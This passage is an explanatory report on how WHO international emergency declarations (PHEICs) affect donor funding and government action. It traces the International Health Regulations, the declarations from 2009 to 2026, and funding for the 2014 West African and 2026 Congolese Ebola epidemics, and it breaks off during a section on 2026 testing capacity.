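# Signaling effects of international emergency declarations on funding, markets and public fear

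## What is an international emergency declaration, and whom does it signal to?

An international emergency declaration is a formal announcement by an international body that an event endangers several countries and needs a joint response. The best-known kind is the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), which the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare over an outbreak or another health threat. WHO has declared nine since 2009, the latest on 17 May 2026 over an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Uganda. A PHEIC comes with no budget, and WHO cannot force any state to act on it, so its effects depend on how others react. Donors may give money, governments may send doctors or shut borders, investors may sell shares, and the public may take precautions or panic.

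### The rules

The power to declare a PHEIC comes from the International Health Regulations (IHR), the treaty that governs how states report and respond to health threats that cross borders. The treaty grew out of the quarantine conferences of the nineteenth century and keeps their aim of protecting against disease while disturbing trade and travel as little as possible. WHO's members rewrote it in 2005. *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017) traces the revision to two connected problems. Governments kept imposing harsher restrictions than the rules allowed, and countries with outbreaks were slow to report them because they expected those restrictions. The SARS epidemic of 2002–2003 made the delays visible worldwide.

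Under the 2005 text, an event is a PHEIC if it is extraordinary, puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease, and may need a coordinated international response. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the declaration of May 2026, applies these three criteria. To show that the event was extraordinary, the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, cited 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in the DRC's Ituri province. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which pointed to a much larger outbreak than had been detected, and no approved vaccine or treatment existed for Bundibugyo virus, the species of Ebola virus responsible. As evidence of international spread, he cited two confirmed cases in Kampala, Uganda's capital, with no apparent link between them. He called for coordination because the extent of the outbreak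 was unknown and control measures had to grow quickly.

States must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that might qualify. The Director-General consults the affected state and convenes an Emergency Committee of outside experts chosen for that event, but the committee only advises. In July 2022 Tedros declared mpox an emergency without its backing, the first time a Director-General had overruled a committee, according to *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, a study of 101 committee statements. In May 2026 he declared an emergency before any committee had met, which he told a WHO (2026) briefing three days later was also a first. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him.

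A declaration has modest legal effects. The Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which are non-binding advice to states and lapse after three months unless he renews them. The recommendations of 22 May 2026, in WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), include contact tracing, safe burials and screening travelers on departure. A state that goes beyond such advice and significantly disrupts international traffic must give WHO its reasons, and WHO may ask it to reconsider. WHO normally keeps a state's outbreak reports confidential, but a PHEIC is one of the conditions that allow it to share them with all other states.

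No article of the IHR releases money when the Director-General declares a PHEIC. In the negotiations over the 2024 amendments, developing countries asked for a new fund but got a "Coordinating Financial Mechanism" to find and coordinate existing financing. WHO has its own contingency fund, but it is small. Three days into the 2026 emergency, with almost 600 suspected cases, Tedros had approved a total of $3.9 million from it.

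### Nine declarations, and a level above them

| Declared | Event | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2009 | H1N1 influenza | August 2010 |
| 5 May 2014 | International spread of poliovirus | Still in force |
| 8 August 2014 | Ebola in West Africa | March 2016 |
| 1 February 2016 | Birth defects and nerve disorders linked to Zika virus | November 2016 |
| 17 July 2019 | Ebola in the eastern DRC (the Kivu epidemic) | June 2020 |
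| 30 January 2020 | COVID-19 | May 2023 |
| 23 July 2022 | Mpox | May 2023 |
| 14 August 2024 | Mpox, a new variant spreading in Central Africa | September 2025 |
| 17 May 2026 | Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus | Still in force |

Until recently, the Director-General had to use the same label for COVID-19 and for a polio emergency now in its thirteenth year. The COVID-19 committee complained of the "restrictive and binary nature" of the choice. The 2024 amendments added a higher level, the pandemic emergency, which took effect on 19 September 2025. The amended wording, in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), limits this level to PHEICs caused by a communicable disease. The disease must have spread widely across several states, exceed what their health systems can handle and cause substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high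 risk of doing each of these. The event must also need rapid international action involving whole governments and societies. WHO's members rejected a proposal for a lower level, an "early action alert" for events short of a PHEIC.

No event has yet received the higher status. Tedros stated on 17 May 2026 that the Bundibugyo epidemic did not meet the criteria, and the committee agreed. WHO rated the risk as high nationally and regionally but low globally. A PHEIC now implies that WHO considered the top level and decided against it, which it could not imply before 2025, though donors and investors may not read it that way. Eleven states, including the United States, Germany and Canada, rejected the 2024 amendments, so the new level does not have the same legal standing everywhere. Seven of them said they did so because their parliaments had to approve the amendments first.

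### How an announcement can change behavior

The simplest way a declaration sends a signal is by conveying news. WHO's experts have weighed reports that other people do not see, so an outsider who knows nothing about Ituri can reasonably infer from a declaration that the situation there is serious. The May 2026 statement also contained facts that would matter to a neighboring country's health ministry or an airline, such as the two unlinked cases in Kampala. Its first version wrongly reported a confirmed case in Kinshasa, the DRC's capital, which WHO corrected the same day after a further test came back negative.

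A declaration's effect cannot come only from the news it carries, because declarations often come late. Worsnop notes that Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, warned of an "unprecedented epidemic" of Ebola in West Africa on 31 March 2014, more than four months before WHO declared an emergency on 8 August. Officials who had followed the outbreak learned little about the virus from the declaration. But a declaration can also turn a widely known fact into common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This matters when one actor's best choice depends on what others will do. For example, a field hospital is a better use of a government's money if others will supply the laboratory and the staff. After a public declaration, that government can expect other governments to be discussing the same question that week, and voters and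 journalists to ask what it did.

Expecting other states to act does not always help. Worsnop distinguishes coordination problems, where states share a goal and lack only a common plan, from cooperation problems, where a state gains in the short run from actions that harm everyone later. A declaration with good advice attached can solve coordination problems but does nothing to solve cooperation problems. It may make them worse, because a government that fears looking idle may impose excess barriers (travel or trade restrictions beyond what WHO recommends).

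Finally, a declaration can have effects without changing what anyone believes or expects, because some laws, funds and plans use it as a trigger. The Bundibugyo declaration started the clock for the 100 Days Mission, an international effort to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of a new threat, according to *Day Zero* (2026) from IPPS, the secretariat that supports the mission. WHO's temporary recommendations also asked the DRC and Uganda to declare emergencies under their own laws, where appropriate, and asked their neighbors to be ready to do so at the first suspected case. One declaration can therefore lead to several national ones, each with its own powers and budget lines. How often that happens is not well established. A research project at the London School of Economics (LSE) examines whether a PHEIC triggers domestic action or releases emergency funds, and whether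 this differs between rich and poor countries.

Each of the three routes should produce a different pattern of reactions, which researchers can test for. If a declaration works by conveying news, the reaction should be largest when the declaration is a surprise and close to zero when everyone expected it. If it works by creating common knowledge, people could react even when the text contains no new facts. If it works as a formal trigger, only bodies whose rules mention a declaration should react, and on the dates those rules set.

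### Four audiences, one word

Donors, governments, investors and the public all hear the same announcement, but WHO wants different things from them. It wants donors (mostly governments, development banks and foundations) to provide money quickly. The May 2026 recommendations have separate sections for the two affected countries, countries that share a land border with them, and all other countries, with risk ratings from "very high" for the DRC down to "low" for distant states. Investors price airlines, hotels and vaccine makers on what they hear, although WHO does not address them. The public needs to be alert in affected areas such as Ituri and mostly calm in distant cities such as Toronto.

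WHO can tailor its recommendations to each group, but every group sees the same word, "emergency". Officials try to compensate for this when they present a declaration. When WHO declared the Kivu epidemic a PHEIC in July 2019, the Director-General and the committee's chair stressed that there was no global threat. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations discussion the next day remarked that they had spent as much time warning against trade and travel restrictions as explaining why people should take the emergency seriously. In the 2026 declaration, WHO likewise told states not to close their borders. Such caveats may work on a health ministry that reads the full text, but they seem less likely to reach someone who sees only the headline.

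### Why the effect is hard to measure

The declaration effect is the difference between what happened after a declaration and what would have happened in the same event without one. Only the former is observable. Suppose that an analyst compares donations, share prices or travel bans before and after the announcement. The comparison mixes two things:

change after the declaration = declaration effect + change that the event would have brought anyway

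A substantial part of the change that follows a declaration would usually have happened anyway, because WHO declares emergencies when things are getting worse. The Bundibugyo statement counted ten confirmed cases. By 24 November, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026), the DRC had reported over 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths. Nobody would attribute that growth to the declaration, but it is much easier to make that mistake with aid budgets and border checks, which would also have grown over those six months without it.

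Other news tends to arrive in the same week as a declaration. On 2 August 2014, two American health workers with Ebola came home from Liberia. Spain had the first confirmed case in continental Europe on 7 August, and WHO declared a PHEIC on 8 August. The committee had begun meeting on 6 August, so people could also have reacted before the declaration, which makes its effect even harder to isolate. In 2019, a case appeared in Goma, a large city with an international airport, three days before the Kivu declaration, and the committee gave that case as its main reason. A donor who gave money on 18 July 2019 might have been responding to the Goma case, to the PHEIC, or to both.

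In the Kivu case, the committee declined to recommend a declaration at three meetings before changing its mind, at one point because it thought formal recommendations would not improve the response. Part of its reasoning for the change was that the world should "take notice and redouble our efforts", although attention is not among the criteria in the IHR. If officials declare emergencies when they expect a declaration to help, the declared events are a selected sample, and their average response could overstate what a declaration would do elsewhere. The bias could also run the other way if WHO declares mainly when donors have already shown that they are not interested. With nine cases across seventeen years and six diseases, statistics alone will not show which bias is larger.

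Worsnop's study of the 2014 Ebola epidemic asks whether the PHEIC provoked restrictions. It counts the states that newly imposed them on each day from 23 March 2014 to 21 January 2015, and tests whether the two weeks after the declaration on 8 August stand out after controlling for the number of cases or deaths and the volume of media coverage. Worsnop also compares the restrictions with rival events, including the repatriations and the Spanish case, and checks whether any other week of the epidemic stands out as much. The daily timing and these checks make the study far more convincing than a before-and-after comparison, but it cannot fully separate the effect of the declaration from those of other alarming events that happened within days of it in early August.

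Controlling for media coverage also needs care. Without the control, a researcher may attribute to the declaration an effect that frightening headlines caused. But a declaration also generates headlines, and if it works partly through them, holding coverage constant removes part of the effect being studied. Worsnop acknowledges this and treats the control as a deliberately hard test. It would be useful to have estimates both with and without the control.

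The field mostly lacks comparable events that WHO never declared. The usual candidate is Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease that a committee considered between 2013 and 2015. Worsnop mentions that states did not put up trade and travel barriers against countries with MERS cases. But the committee held back because it did not consider transmission between people established, and because the outbreaks seemed largely confined to healthcare settings. Those facts would have reassured governments and investors whatever WHO decided.

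Mullen, Potter and colleagues, in *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees*, reviewed 66 statements on nine events and found that the committees interpreted the criteria vaguely and applied them unevenly. This much-criticized inconsistency is bad for WHO's credibility, but the more arbitrary the decisions are, the fairer it is to compare declared events with undeclared ones. The closest thing to an experiment may be when a committee declines to recommend a declaration and later recommends one for the same event. The COVID-19 committee did this within a week in January 2020. The disease and the experts were the same on both dates, but the outbreak had changed, and the committee attributed its reversal to the additional cases that had turned up in other countries that week.

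## Do emergency declarations bring in donor money, and how fast does it arrive?

Donors have promised large sums after some declarations, but they have usually been slow to pay. The two largest Ebola epidemics on record are the West African one of 2014–2016 and the current one in the DRC. About five months after WHO declared each of them an emergency, donors had promised roughly $3 billion and paid a little over a third of it. It is unclear whether the declarations brought in this money, because both epidemics grew enormously during those months and donors might have given as much without them.

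### Promises and payments

*International donations to the Ebola virus outbreak* (Grépin, 2015) explains that the UN's Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) separates pledges, commitments and disbursements in its Financial Tracking Service, a public database of emergency aid. News reports often treat the three as the same thing. A pledge is a non-binding announcement that a donor intends to give. A commitment is a contractual obligation, almost always a signed contract between the donor and the recipient organization. A disbursement, which OCHA calls a "paid contribution", is the actual transfer of money or goods. OCHA counts both commitments and payments as "funded", so nearly all of a donor's pledge can be listed as "funded" before much money has been transferred.

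Disbursed money may still take time to reach patients. The database records only the payment to the first recipient, often a UN agency or a charity, which may pass the money on to others. If a government pays a UN agency in June and the agency's local partner hires a burial team in August, the database shows a payment in June.

### West Africa in 2014

Grépin, then a health policy researcher at New York University, used this database to track donations for Ebola up to 31 December 2014. WHO had asked for $4.8 million in early April, and donors pledged $7 million. On 1 August, a week before the declaration, WHO and the presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone asked for $71 million. Officials had set the target far too low at the start, and the estimate rose to $490 million in late August, $600 million within a week, almost $1 billion on 16 September and $1.5 billion by mid-November.

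By the end of the year donors had pledged $2.89 billion, nearly twice what international organizations had requested, but had paid only $1.09 billion, or 38% of the pledges. Grépin also writes that payments came to "two thirds" of the estimated need (73%, if the need was $1.5 billion), which is easy to misquote as the share of pledges paid.

Grépin estimates that the affected countries did not receive the first $500 million until at least mid-October, ten weeks after the declaration, or the first $1 billion until at least December. The true dates may be later, because the database records when donors made pledges but has limited information on when they paid them. The United States had paid or contractually committed 95% of its pledges of over $900 million, while the World Bank had done so for only about half of its $230 million. The totals exclude loans, which made up a large part of the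 World Bank's funding.

*Funding to Fight Ebola* (2015), a Center for Global Development blog post that accompanied the study, attributes the late funding to two delays. International leaders, particularly WHO, were slow to ask for money, and donors' money was then slow to reach the countries after each pledge. An early declaration could plausibly bring the appeal forward. It would not speed up the contracts, transfers and hiring that follow a pledge, and Grépin considered the existing contracting procedures too slow for an epidemic.

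### How far the ledgers disagree

The 38% figure depends on the source. *A systematic examination of international funding flows* (Quirk, Gheorghe and Hauck, 2021) compared three databases with totals from published articles on funding for Ebola and Zika between 2014 and 2019. Disbursements for Ebola were $2.5–3.2 billion in the databases but at least twice as high in the articles, with a highest estimate of $13.1 billion. One UN report had a total for money paid toward the West African epidemic that was almost six times Grépin's, although the report covered fewer months. It also put pledges at over $9 billion, so by its figures donors had paid well over half of what they promised.

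Some of this gap probably comes from double counting, since a government's grant to a UN agency can appear again when the agency passes it on. The sources also differ on what the money was for. In a database run by Georgetown University, 54% of the disbursements to Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone were for social and economic recovery. In the articles, 97–98% of what donors disbursed was for the outbreak response. These records therefore don't show how much money was spent on fighting the virus in 2014 rather than on repairing the damage afterwards.

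According to the articles on Zika, donors disbursed over $1 billion more than they had pledged, the reverse of the pattern for Ebola. Quirk and colleagues suggest that donors may have paid without pledging first, or that nobody recorded the pledges. Paying without pledging seems plausible because 95% of the money from the United States, the largest donor, went to American agencies and jurisdictions, and a government has little reason to pledge money to itself. But the Zika figures come from only eight articles, and the two databases that cover Zika show disbursements of just $150–180 million, so the surplus may partly result from poor records.

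Even allowing for these problems, donor funding differs greatly between emergencies. In *Follow the money*, Robertson, Graeden and colleagues (2024) added up the international response money that donors disbursed for each of the seven PHEICs declared between 2009 and 2022. The totals range from $23 million for H1N1 influenza to over $65 billion for COVID-19, almost 3,000 times as much for an event with the same legal status. COVID-19 received about 85% of the $76 billion total, leaving some $11 billion for the other six emergencies together, including the 2022 mpox outbreak.

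These totals exclude what governments spent at home, which matters for H1N1 because rich countries mostly pay for their own response to an influenza outbreak. The tracking platform dates only from 2016, so its data for 2009 may be incomplete. Still, only a very large error would overturn the main finding that the PHEIC label does not determine how much money donors provide.

### The Ebola epidemic of 2026

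In 2026, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, appealed for $319 million shortly after the DRC declared the outbreak on 15 May. WHO declared a PHEIC two days later. In 2014, more than four months passed between Guinea's first report to WHO and the PHEIC declaration.

Some funds responded within days. Nairametrics (2026) reported that the UN's humanitarian chief, Tom Fletcher, allocated up to $60 million from the Central Emergency Response Fund on 22 May. By 2 June, the board of the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank set up in 2022 to help poorer countries prepare for outbreaks, had approved up to $220.6 million, according to allAfrica's *Pandemic Fund Announces Emergency Funding for Ebola Response* (2026).

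Most of the Pandemic Fund's package was not new money, though. Up to $175.7 million came from projects already under way in the DRC and other at-risk countries, which could now spend their grants on Ebola instead. The remaining $44.9 million came from faster approval of financing for Uganda, the Central African Republic and the Republic of the Congo. The board's decision changed what the money was for and when countries could have it, but apparently added little or nothing to what the fund would have spent in the region anyway. Similarly, when the UN and its partners appealed for $15.8 million in Uganda on 27 May, they had already "mobilized and repurposed" $3.1 million, according to United Nations in Uganda's *Ebola* (2026).

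*WHO announces $668 million six-month plan to fight Ebola* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that WHO and Africa CDC presented a $518 million joint six-month plan on 5 June (the headline is in Singapore dollars). An emergency African Union meeting on 16 June produced pledges of $910 million. Two days later, an Africa CDC official said that donors had released less than $90 million of this, according to allAfrica's *Ebola Death Toll in DRC and Uganda Passes 200* (2026). Reports that donors had paid under 10% of their pledges were therefore correct, but two days was too soon to judge donors.

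A fairer test came a month later. The African Union meeting had resolved that donors should provide and disburse the full $518 million within four weeks, according to Health Policy Watch's *Ebola Outbreak is Three Times Bigger Than Previous Outbreaks at Four Weeks*. On 16 July, two days after that deadline, Tedros said the plan was still more than $400 million short, according to Xinhua's *WHO says DR Congo Ebola outbreak is outpacing response* (2026).

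WHO's own appeal, for $115 million, was better funded in percentage terms, but its funding grew little. WHO had secured about 35% of the money by 4 June, according to Nigerian NewsDirect (2026), and about 40% by 14 July, according to Reuters' *WHO says it has less than half funding needed to fight Ebola* (2026). Funding therefore rose by roughly $6 million in forty days, while confirmed cases rose about fivefold.

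The largest total came from a meeting of foreign ministers that the United States convened in New York on 23 September. Africa CDC's *G20+ Mobilises U.S.$2.9 Billion for Ebola Response* (2026) reports about $2.9 billion in cash and in-kind "commitments". Cullinan (2026), in *Almost $3 Billion Raised For DRC's Ebola Outbreak*, calls them pledges, which seems the safer word because nobody reported that donors had signed contracts for the full amount. Only $700 million was new that week, so donors had already promised about $2.2 billion before the ministers met.

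The headline figure also seems to include money for more than fighting the outbreak. Africa CDC lists €500 million from the European Union, some of it for research and longer-term health security in the region, and more than $433 million from the World Bank for response and preparedness. The United States was the largest donor, with about $887 million.

An Africa CDC official said donors had disbursed 35% of about $3 billion in pledges by 22 October, according to Xinhua's *Africa CDC calls for urgent Ebola funding as cases spread* (2026). That would be about $1.05 billion. In mid-November, allAfrica's *Ebola Funds Not Reaching Frontline Workers in DR Congo, Says MSF* (2026) put disbursements to response organizations at $962 million. This later figure may be lower because it predates the report or leaves out some kinds of payment. By either figure, donors had paid about a third of what they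 promised. If none of the $700 million from New York had arrived by 22 October, they had paid a little under half of the older pledges.

Meanwhile, the need for money kept growing. In late June, Africa CDC put the combined cost of the health and humanitarian response at $1.4 billion, according to Xinhua's *1.4 bln USD needed to finance Ebola response* (2026). By 17 November, the DRC had recorded 11,613 confirmed cases, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Eight days later, WHO and Africa CDC published a plan running until May 2027 that would need about $1.58 billion, according to Xinhua's *Ebola cases surpass 12,000 in DR Congo as outbreak remains acute* (2026).

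| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases | Pledged so far | Disbursed so far | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May | 8 | – | – | Cullinan |
| 5 June | 381 | – | – | The Straits Times |
| 18 June | 894 | $910 million | under $90 million | allAfrica |
| 25 June | 1,138 | $910 million | about $118 million | Xinhua |
| 16 July | 2,124 | – | under $118 million for the joint plan | Xinhua |
| 24 September | 7,820 | over $2.9 billion | – | Cullinan |
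| 22 October | 9,735 | about $3 billion | about $1.05 billion | Xinhua |
| 17 November | 11,613 | – | – | WHO |

Only some of these counts include cases outside the DRC, but the difference is small. Uganda, the worst-affected of the other countries, had 20 cases by mid-July. The dollar amounts for 25 June and 22 October are calculated from Africa CDC's percentages, and the 16 July amount from the reported shortfall.

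### Money that nobody can trace

In October, Africa CDC and Congolese officials said that more than $700 million in Ebola aid was unaccounted for and asked organizations for more information about their spending, according to ABC News' *Millions of dollars are unaccounted for in Ebola response, officials say* (2026). Disbursements totaled $962 million, so officials could trace only about $260 million, or 9% of what donors had pledged by then.

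UN agencies and charities may have spent much of the "unaccounted for" money as donors intended, but without telling the government. Officials had the same trouble tracking money in 2014, when only 11.5% of resources went directly to the governments of affected countries. But allAfrica also reported that Médecins Sans Frontières had complained that money was not reaching the front line. The charity described unpaid and poorly trained health workers, shortages of essential supplies, and ambulances without fuel. So even the disbursement figures probably overstate how much help had arrived.

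### Did the money follow the declaration or the epidemic?

The evidence best fits a modest role for the declaration. It may have helped bring early appeals and pledges, but the size of the epidemic and the timing of diplomatic meetings seem to explain more of the total funding.

The early pledges of 2026 are the best evidence that an emergency declaration brings in donor money. One month after the declaration, donors had promised $910 million for an epidemic with fewer than 900 confirmed cases, or about $1 million per case. In 2014 they made few pledges before September, although the epidemic had been known since March. The much earlier pledges in 2026 suggest that donors were responding to more than the number of sick people. Grépin also credits the 2014 declaration with having "set into motion" the international response.

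Other explanations for the difference are possible. Donors in 2026 remembered West Africa, and they faced a virus with no approved vaccine that was spreading faster than any earlier Ebola outbreak. Africa CDC had also declared its own emergency. And donors' silence before August 2014 does not show that they were ignoring an undeclared outbreak, because WHO had asked for too little in April and they had pledged more than it requested.

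A declaration could also bring in money less directly, by leading WHO to ask for more. Within about three weeks of the 2014 Ebola declaration, the official request had risen from $71 million to $490 million. After calling the outbreak an international emergency, WHO would have found it hard to keep asking for only $71 million. But the epidemic was out of control by then, and WHO might have raised its request anyway.

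The legal status of the 2026 epidemic has not changed since 17 May, but pledges more than tripled between June and October. The epidemic's elevenfold growth over those months can explain that increase more easily than the declaration, which was already a month old in June. Payments kept pace with cases, as donors had disbursed about $100,000 per confirmed case by mid-June and about $108,000 by late October. Pledges per case fell from about $1 million to about $310,000 over the same period. Donors may have made the early pledges out of alarm about what might happen, then paid as the work on the ground grew.

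Two dates are too few to support a firm conclusion, and funding looks worse in the months between them. By 16 July, cases had nearly doubled since late June, but the joint plan had received less than $118 million. Xinhua's *UN officials urge stronger Ebola response in DR Congo* (2026) reports that the UN's Ebola coordinator, Julien Harneis, said at the end of July that cases were doubling every 20 days and that the response was falling further behind the epidemic. Donations to WHO's own appeal barely increased as cases grew. In 2014, funding was not closely related to case numbers across countries either. Liberia received about $110,000 per case in donations earmarked for it, while Sierra Leone, which had more cases, received about $49,000 per case.

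Comparing the two epidemics gives some support to the idea that declarations bring in money. At the end of 2014, 145 days after WHO's declaration on the West African epidemic, donors had pledged $2.89 billion and paid $1.09 billion. On 22 October 2026, 158 days after the declaration on the Congolese epidemic, they had pledged about $3 billion and paid about $1.05 billion. The West African epidemic had about 20,000 cases by the end of 2014, roughly twice as many as the Congolese one. If funding depended only on an epidemic's size, donors should have paid much more in 2014. The similar totals would make sense if a declaration started a process of appeals, pledges and contracts that takes about five months to produce a billion dollars, regardless of the epidemic's size. They could also be a coincidence. The figures come from different ledgers and are not adjusted for twelve years of inflation,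 and the two case counts may not use the same definition.

The effect of a declaration is hard to estimate partly because donors like to announce money at meetings, so pledge dates partly reflect the diplomatic calendar. Donors announced the $910 million at the African Union's meeting in June and the $700 million at the New York meeting in September, which coincided with the annual gathering of leaders at the UN. A government may have decided in August to give and waited until 23 September to say so. Researchers would do better to use the dates on which donors signed contracts or made transfers, but the Financial Tracking Service records those dates least well.

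Funds that use a PHEIC as a formal trigger should give a cleaner test of whether declarations bring in money, and the Pandemic Fund is the nearest case in 2026. Its board said its decision "follows" WHO's declaration and also mentioned Africa CDC's. But it did not say its rules required either declaration, and it had to hold an extraordinary meeting and vote. The board seems to have treated WHO's declaration as a good reason to act rather than as an automatic trigger. The UN's emergency fund moved even faster, and Fletcher justified the allocation by the need to "get ahead of" the outbreak.

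What the two funds had in common was access to money that donors had already provided, so they did not need to wait for a pledge. This may matter more for speed than the declaration does. A trigger can also fail if the people who control it hesitate. The Center for Global Development made this point about 2014: even if a contingency fund had existed, it was unclear whether WHO's Director-General at the time, Margaret Chan, would have released the money, given how late the declaration came. (A later section discusses proposals for automatic finance.)

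Cuts to foreign aid since 2025 complicate the comparison further, because they could affect both the size of an outbreak and the funding to fight it. With less aid for laboratories and disease surveillance, a country may detect an outbreak later, when it is larger and costs more to stop. Donors with smaller aid budgets may also give less or give more slowly. So even if a declaration in 2026 increased donations, the donor response could still have been disappointing.

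ISGlobal, a health research institute in Barcelona, considers the DRC's 2012 outbreak the most important comparison for 2026. The same species of Ebola virus caused both outbreaks, and ISGlobal credits aid-funded surveillance with helping to contain the first before it became international news. This is some evidence that aid matters before an emergency, but one contained outbreak isn't enough to establish how much of the 2026 epidemic was due to aid cuts. Conflict and a late start to testing for the right virus could also explain it.

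Donors also still seem to care about Ebola. In nominal terms, their pledges were as large five months after the declaration as they had been in 2014, and the United States was again the largest donor. The cuts could still have done harm that these totals do not show, for example if governments took the Ebola money from other health programs. ISGlobal calls the containment of the 2012 outbreak an "invisible win" because the surveillance that made it possible earned no political credit. Donors who wait for a declaration end up funding the response to outbreaks that surveillance failed to stop.

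## Do governments and responders act faster once an emergency is declared?

A declaration alone doesn't seem to make governments act quickly. Most did little in the weeks after WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency in January 2020. In 2014, the United States took about six weeks after the Ebola declaration to commit troops and health officers to West Africa. Responders in the DRC built up faster in 2026, but WHO had sent a team before the declaration, and the virus still spread faster than the response. The most plausible case of a WHO announcement prompting faster action is its description of COVID-19 as a "pandemic" in March 2020, but that term had no standing under the IHR.

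### Few national laws mention a PHEIC

A PHEIC could work as a formal trigger for national emergency powers, but few countries seem to have laws that make it one. *A legal mapping of 48 WHO member states' inclusion of public health* (2024), published in *The Lancet*, searched national emergency legislation for the terms "PHEIC" and "pandemic". Only 16% of the countries (about eight) referred to a PHEIC, while 37.5% (18) referred to a pandemic. The share with an automatic trigger is probably below 16%, because a law can mention a PHEIC without attaching any power to it.

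Governments can still use a declaration that their laws do not mention. Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) reports that during COVID-19 governments routinely cited the PHEIC in executive decrees and to justify restrictions, and that courts considered it when judging whether those restrictions were lawful and proportionate. A declaration therefore gives ministers who already want to act a better legal defense, but those who would rather wait still can, because no country has to link WHO's advice to its emergency powers.

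This suggests that declarations play little formal role in triggering national powers, at least in the countries studied. It doesn't show how often governments choose to act because of a declaration. LSE researchers are studying that question, but their project description includes no findings.

### "Emergency" in January, "pandemic" in March

WHO raised the alarm about COVID-19 twice, which allows an unusual comparison. It declared a PHEIC on 30 January 2020, and Tedros called the disease a pandemic on 11 March.

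Most countries did not follow the initial COVID-19 emergency declaration with "forceful and immediate responses", concluded *Report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response* (2021), a review of the world's handling of the pandemic. Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* reported that the panel called February 2020 "a lost month" and asked why the declaration had not prompted more action. *The adoption of international travel measures during the first year* found that 60% of WHO's members had already adopted some kind of international travel measure by the time of the declaration. But the panel complained that too many countries then waited to see what would happen instead of trying hard to contain the virus.

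Clift (2020), in *Coronavirus*, a commentary for the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that WHO's second announcement did prompt governments to act. The United Kingdom launched its strategy the next day. President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March and mentioned WHO's announcement in passing. Within a week, at least 16 other countries had announced lockdowns of varying strictness.

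Clift admits that WHO's announcement may not have caused these measures, because governments could by then see the virus spreading rapidly. Italy had locked down nationwide on 9 March, which may have influenced other European governments more than anything WHO said. Clift still finds it "difficult to believe" that the announcement had no effect.

The list of lockdowns seems to fit the Italian explanation better. Fifteen of the 16 countries are in Europe, and the other is Canada. If WHO's choice of word had been the main cause, the early lockdowns would probably have been more widely scattered.

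But governments elsewhere soon tightened their rules too. Researchers at Oxford scored each country's restrictions from 0 to 100 on a "stringency index". According to *A year of living distantly*, 90% of countries scored between 0 and 25 at the beginning of March, and 90% scored between 45 and 95 by the end. The shift came in the third and fourth weeks of March, just after WHO's announcement. Most countries had not yet recorded a COVID-19 death, so local conditions cannot explain why they all moved at once. Their governments must have been reacting largely to something abroad, but that could have been WHO's announcement, the news from Italy or their neighbors' lockdowns.

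*The relationship between time to a high COVID-19 response level and timing* used the same index to sort 148 countries into four groups by when their response began. The cutoffs were 13 January, 12 February and 11 March. The last is the date of the pandemic announcement, and none matches the date of the PHEIC declaration. This is weak evidence, because with cutoffs about four weeks apart, one could easily fall near an important date by chance. The grouping also shows that many governments had started to respond before the pandemic announcement.

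If the second announcement did more than the first, a simple explanation is that people know what a pandemic is. Clift describes public recognition of the term PHEIC as "extremely low". The second announcement's legal status would not explain the difference. *To tier or not to tier* explains that Tedros's authority to call COVID-19 a pandemic came from a 2017 WHO guide on influenza, not from the IHR. National laws mention pandemics more often than PHEICs, but fewer than two in five of the countries in the *Lancet* study had such a law, too few to account for a nearly worldwide change.

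WHO had held back from using the word "pandemic" because it feared that governments would take it to mean that containment had failed, and give up. Judging by the lockdowns, most of them did not give up. Still, I would not assume that the word would have worked in early February. Governments had just failed to act on a PHEIC, and they were not yet watching Italy lock down, as they were when WHO used the word in March.

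### Six weeks in 2014

On 24 July 2014, two weeks before declaring the West African Ebola epidemic a PHEIC, WHO gave it Grade 3, the highest level on its internal scale of seriousness, according to Siedner, Gostin and colleagues (2015) in *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies*. The grade attracted less attention than the PHEIC declaration.

Attention did not quickly bring personnel, though. Six weeks passed between the PHEIC and the main American commitment of $750 million, 3,000 military personnel and 65 officers of the US Public Health Service. Siedner and colleagues' figures show that total cases rose in that time from about 1,100 to over 6,500, and deaths from under 1,000 to about 3,000. Cases were therefore doubling roughly every 16 days. A plan that suited the epidemic in early August would have been about six times too small by the time the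 United States announced its commitment, and the troops still had to travel there.

Siedner and colleagues think that WHO's late declaration probably slowed the response, but that a declaration does little good unless money and staff are ready. Whether an earlier declaration would have helped depends on what caused the six-week delay. If American officials needed six weeks to plan and approve a deployment, a declaration in June could have brought the commitment forward to the summer. But if they were persuaded by the thousands of cases, an earlier declaration might only have lengthened the wait.

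The United States reacted much sooner in 2026, but its first steps mainly protected Americans. It restricted entry within days and negotiated a quarantine facility for its own citizens on a Kenyan military base, with American staff and no role for Kenya's health authorities. A Kenyan court suspended the plan. Völkerrechtsblog contrasts this with the earlier cancellation of about 80% of the US aid agency's global health awards, which eliminated the jobs of thousands of community health workers who had helped to spot outbreaks. The European Union, meanwhile, flew in 100 tonnes of emergency supplies.

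### Beds, laboratories and missing contacts in 2026

WHO's field staff went to Ituri before the PHEIC was declared. Tedros told a WHO (2026) briefing that they went after a report of suspected cases on 5 May. A laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed Ebola on 14 May, three days before the declaration, but it could run only 30 tests a day. In early June, Health Policy Watch reported a shortage of test kits and problems detecting the Bundibugyo species with existing tests.

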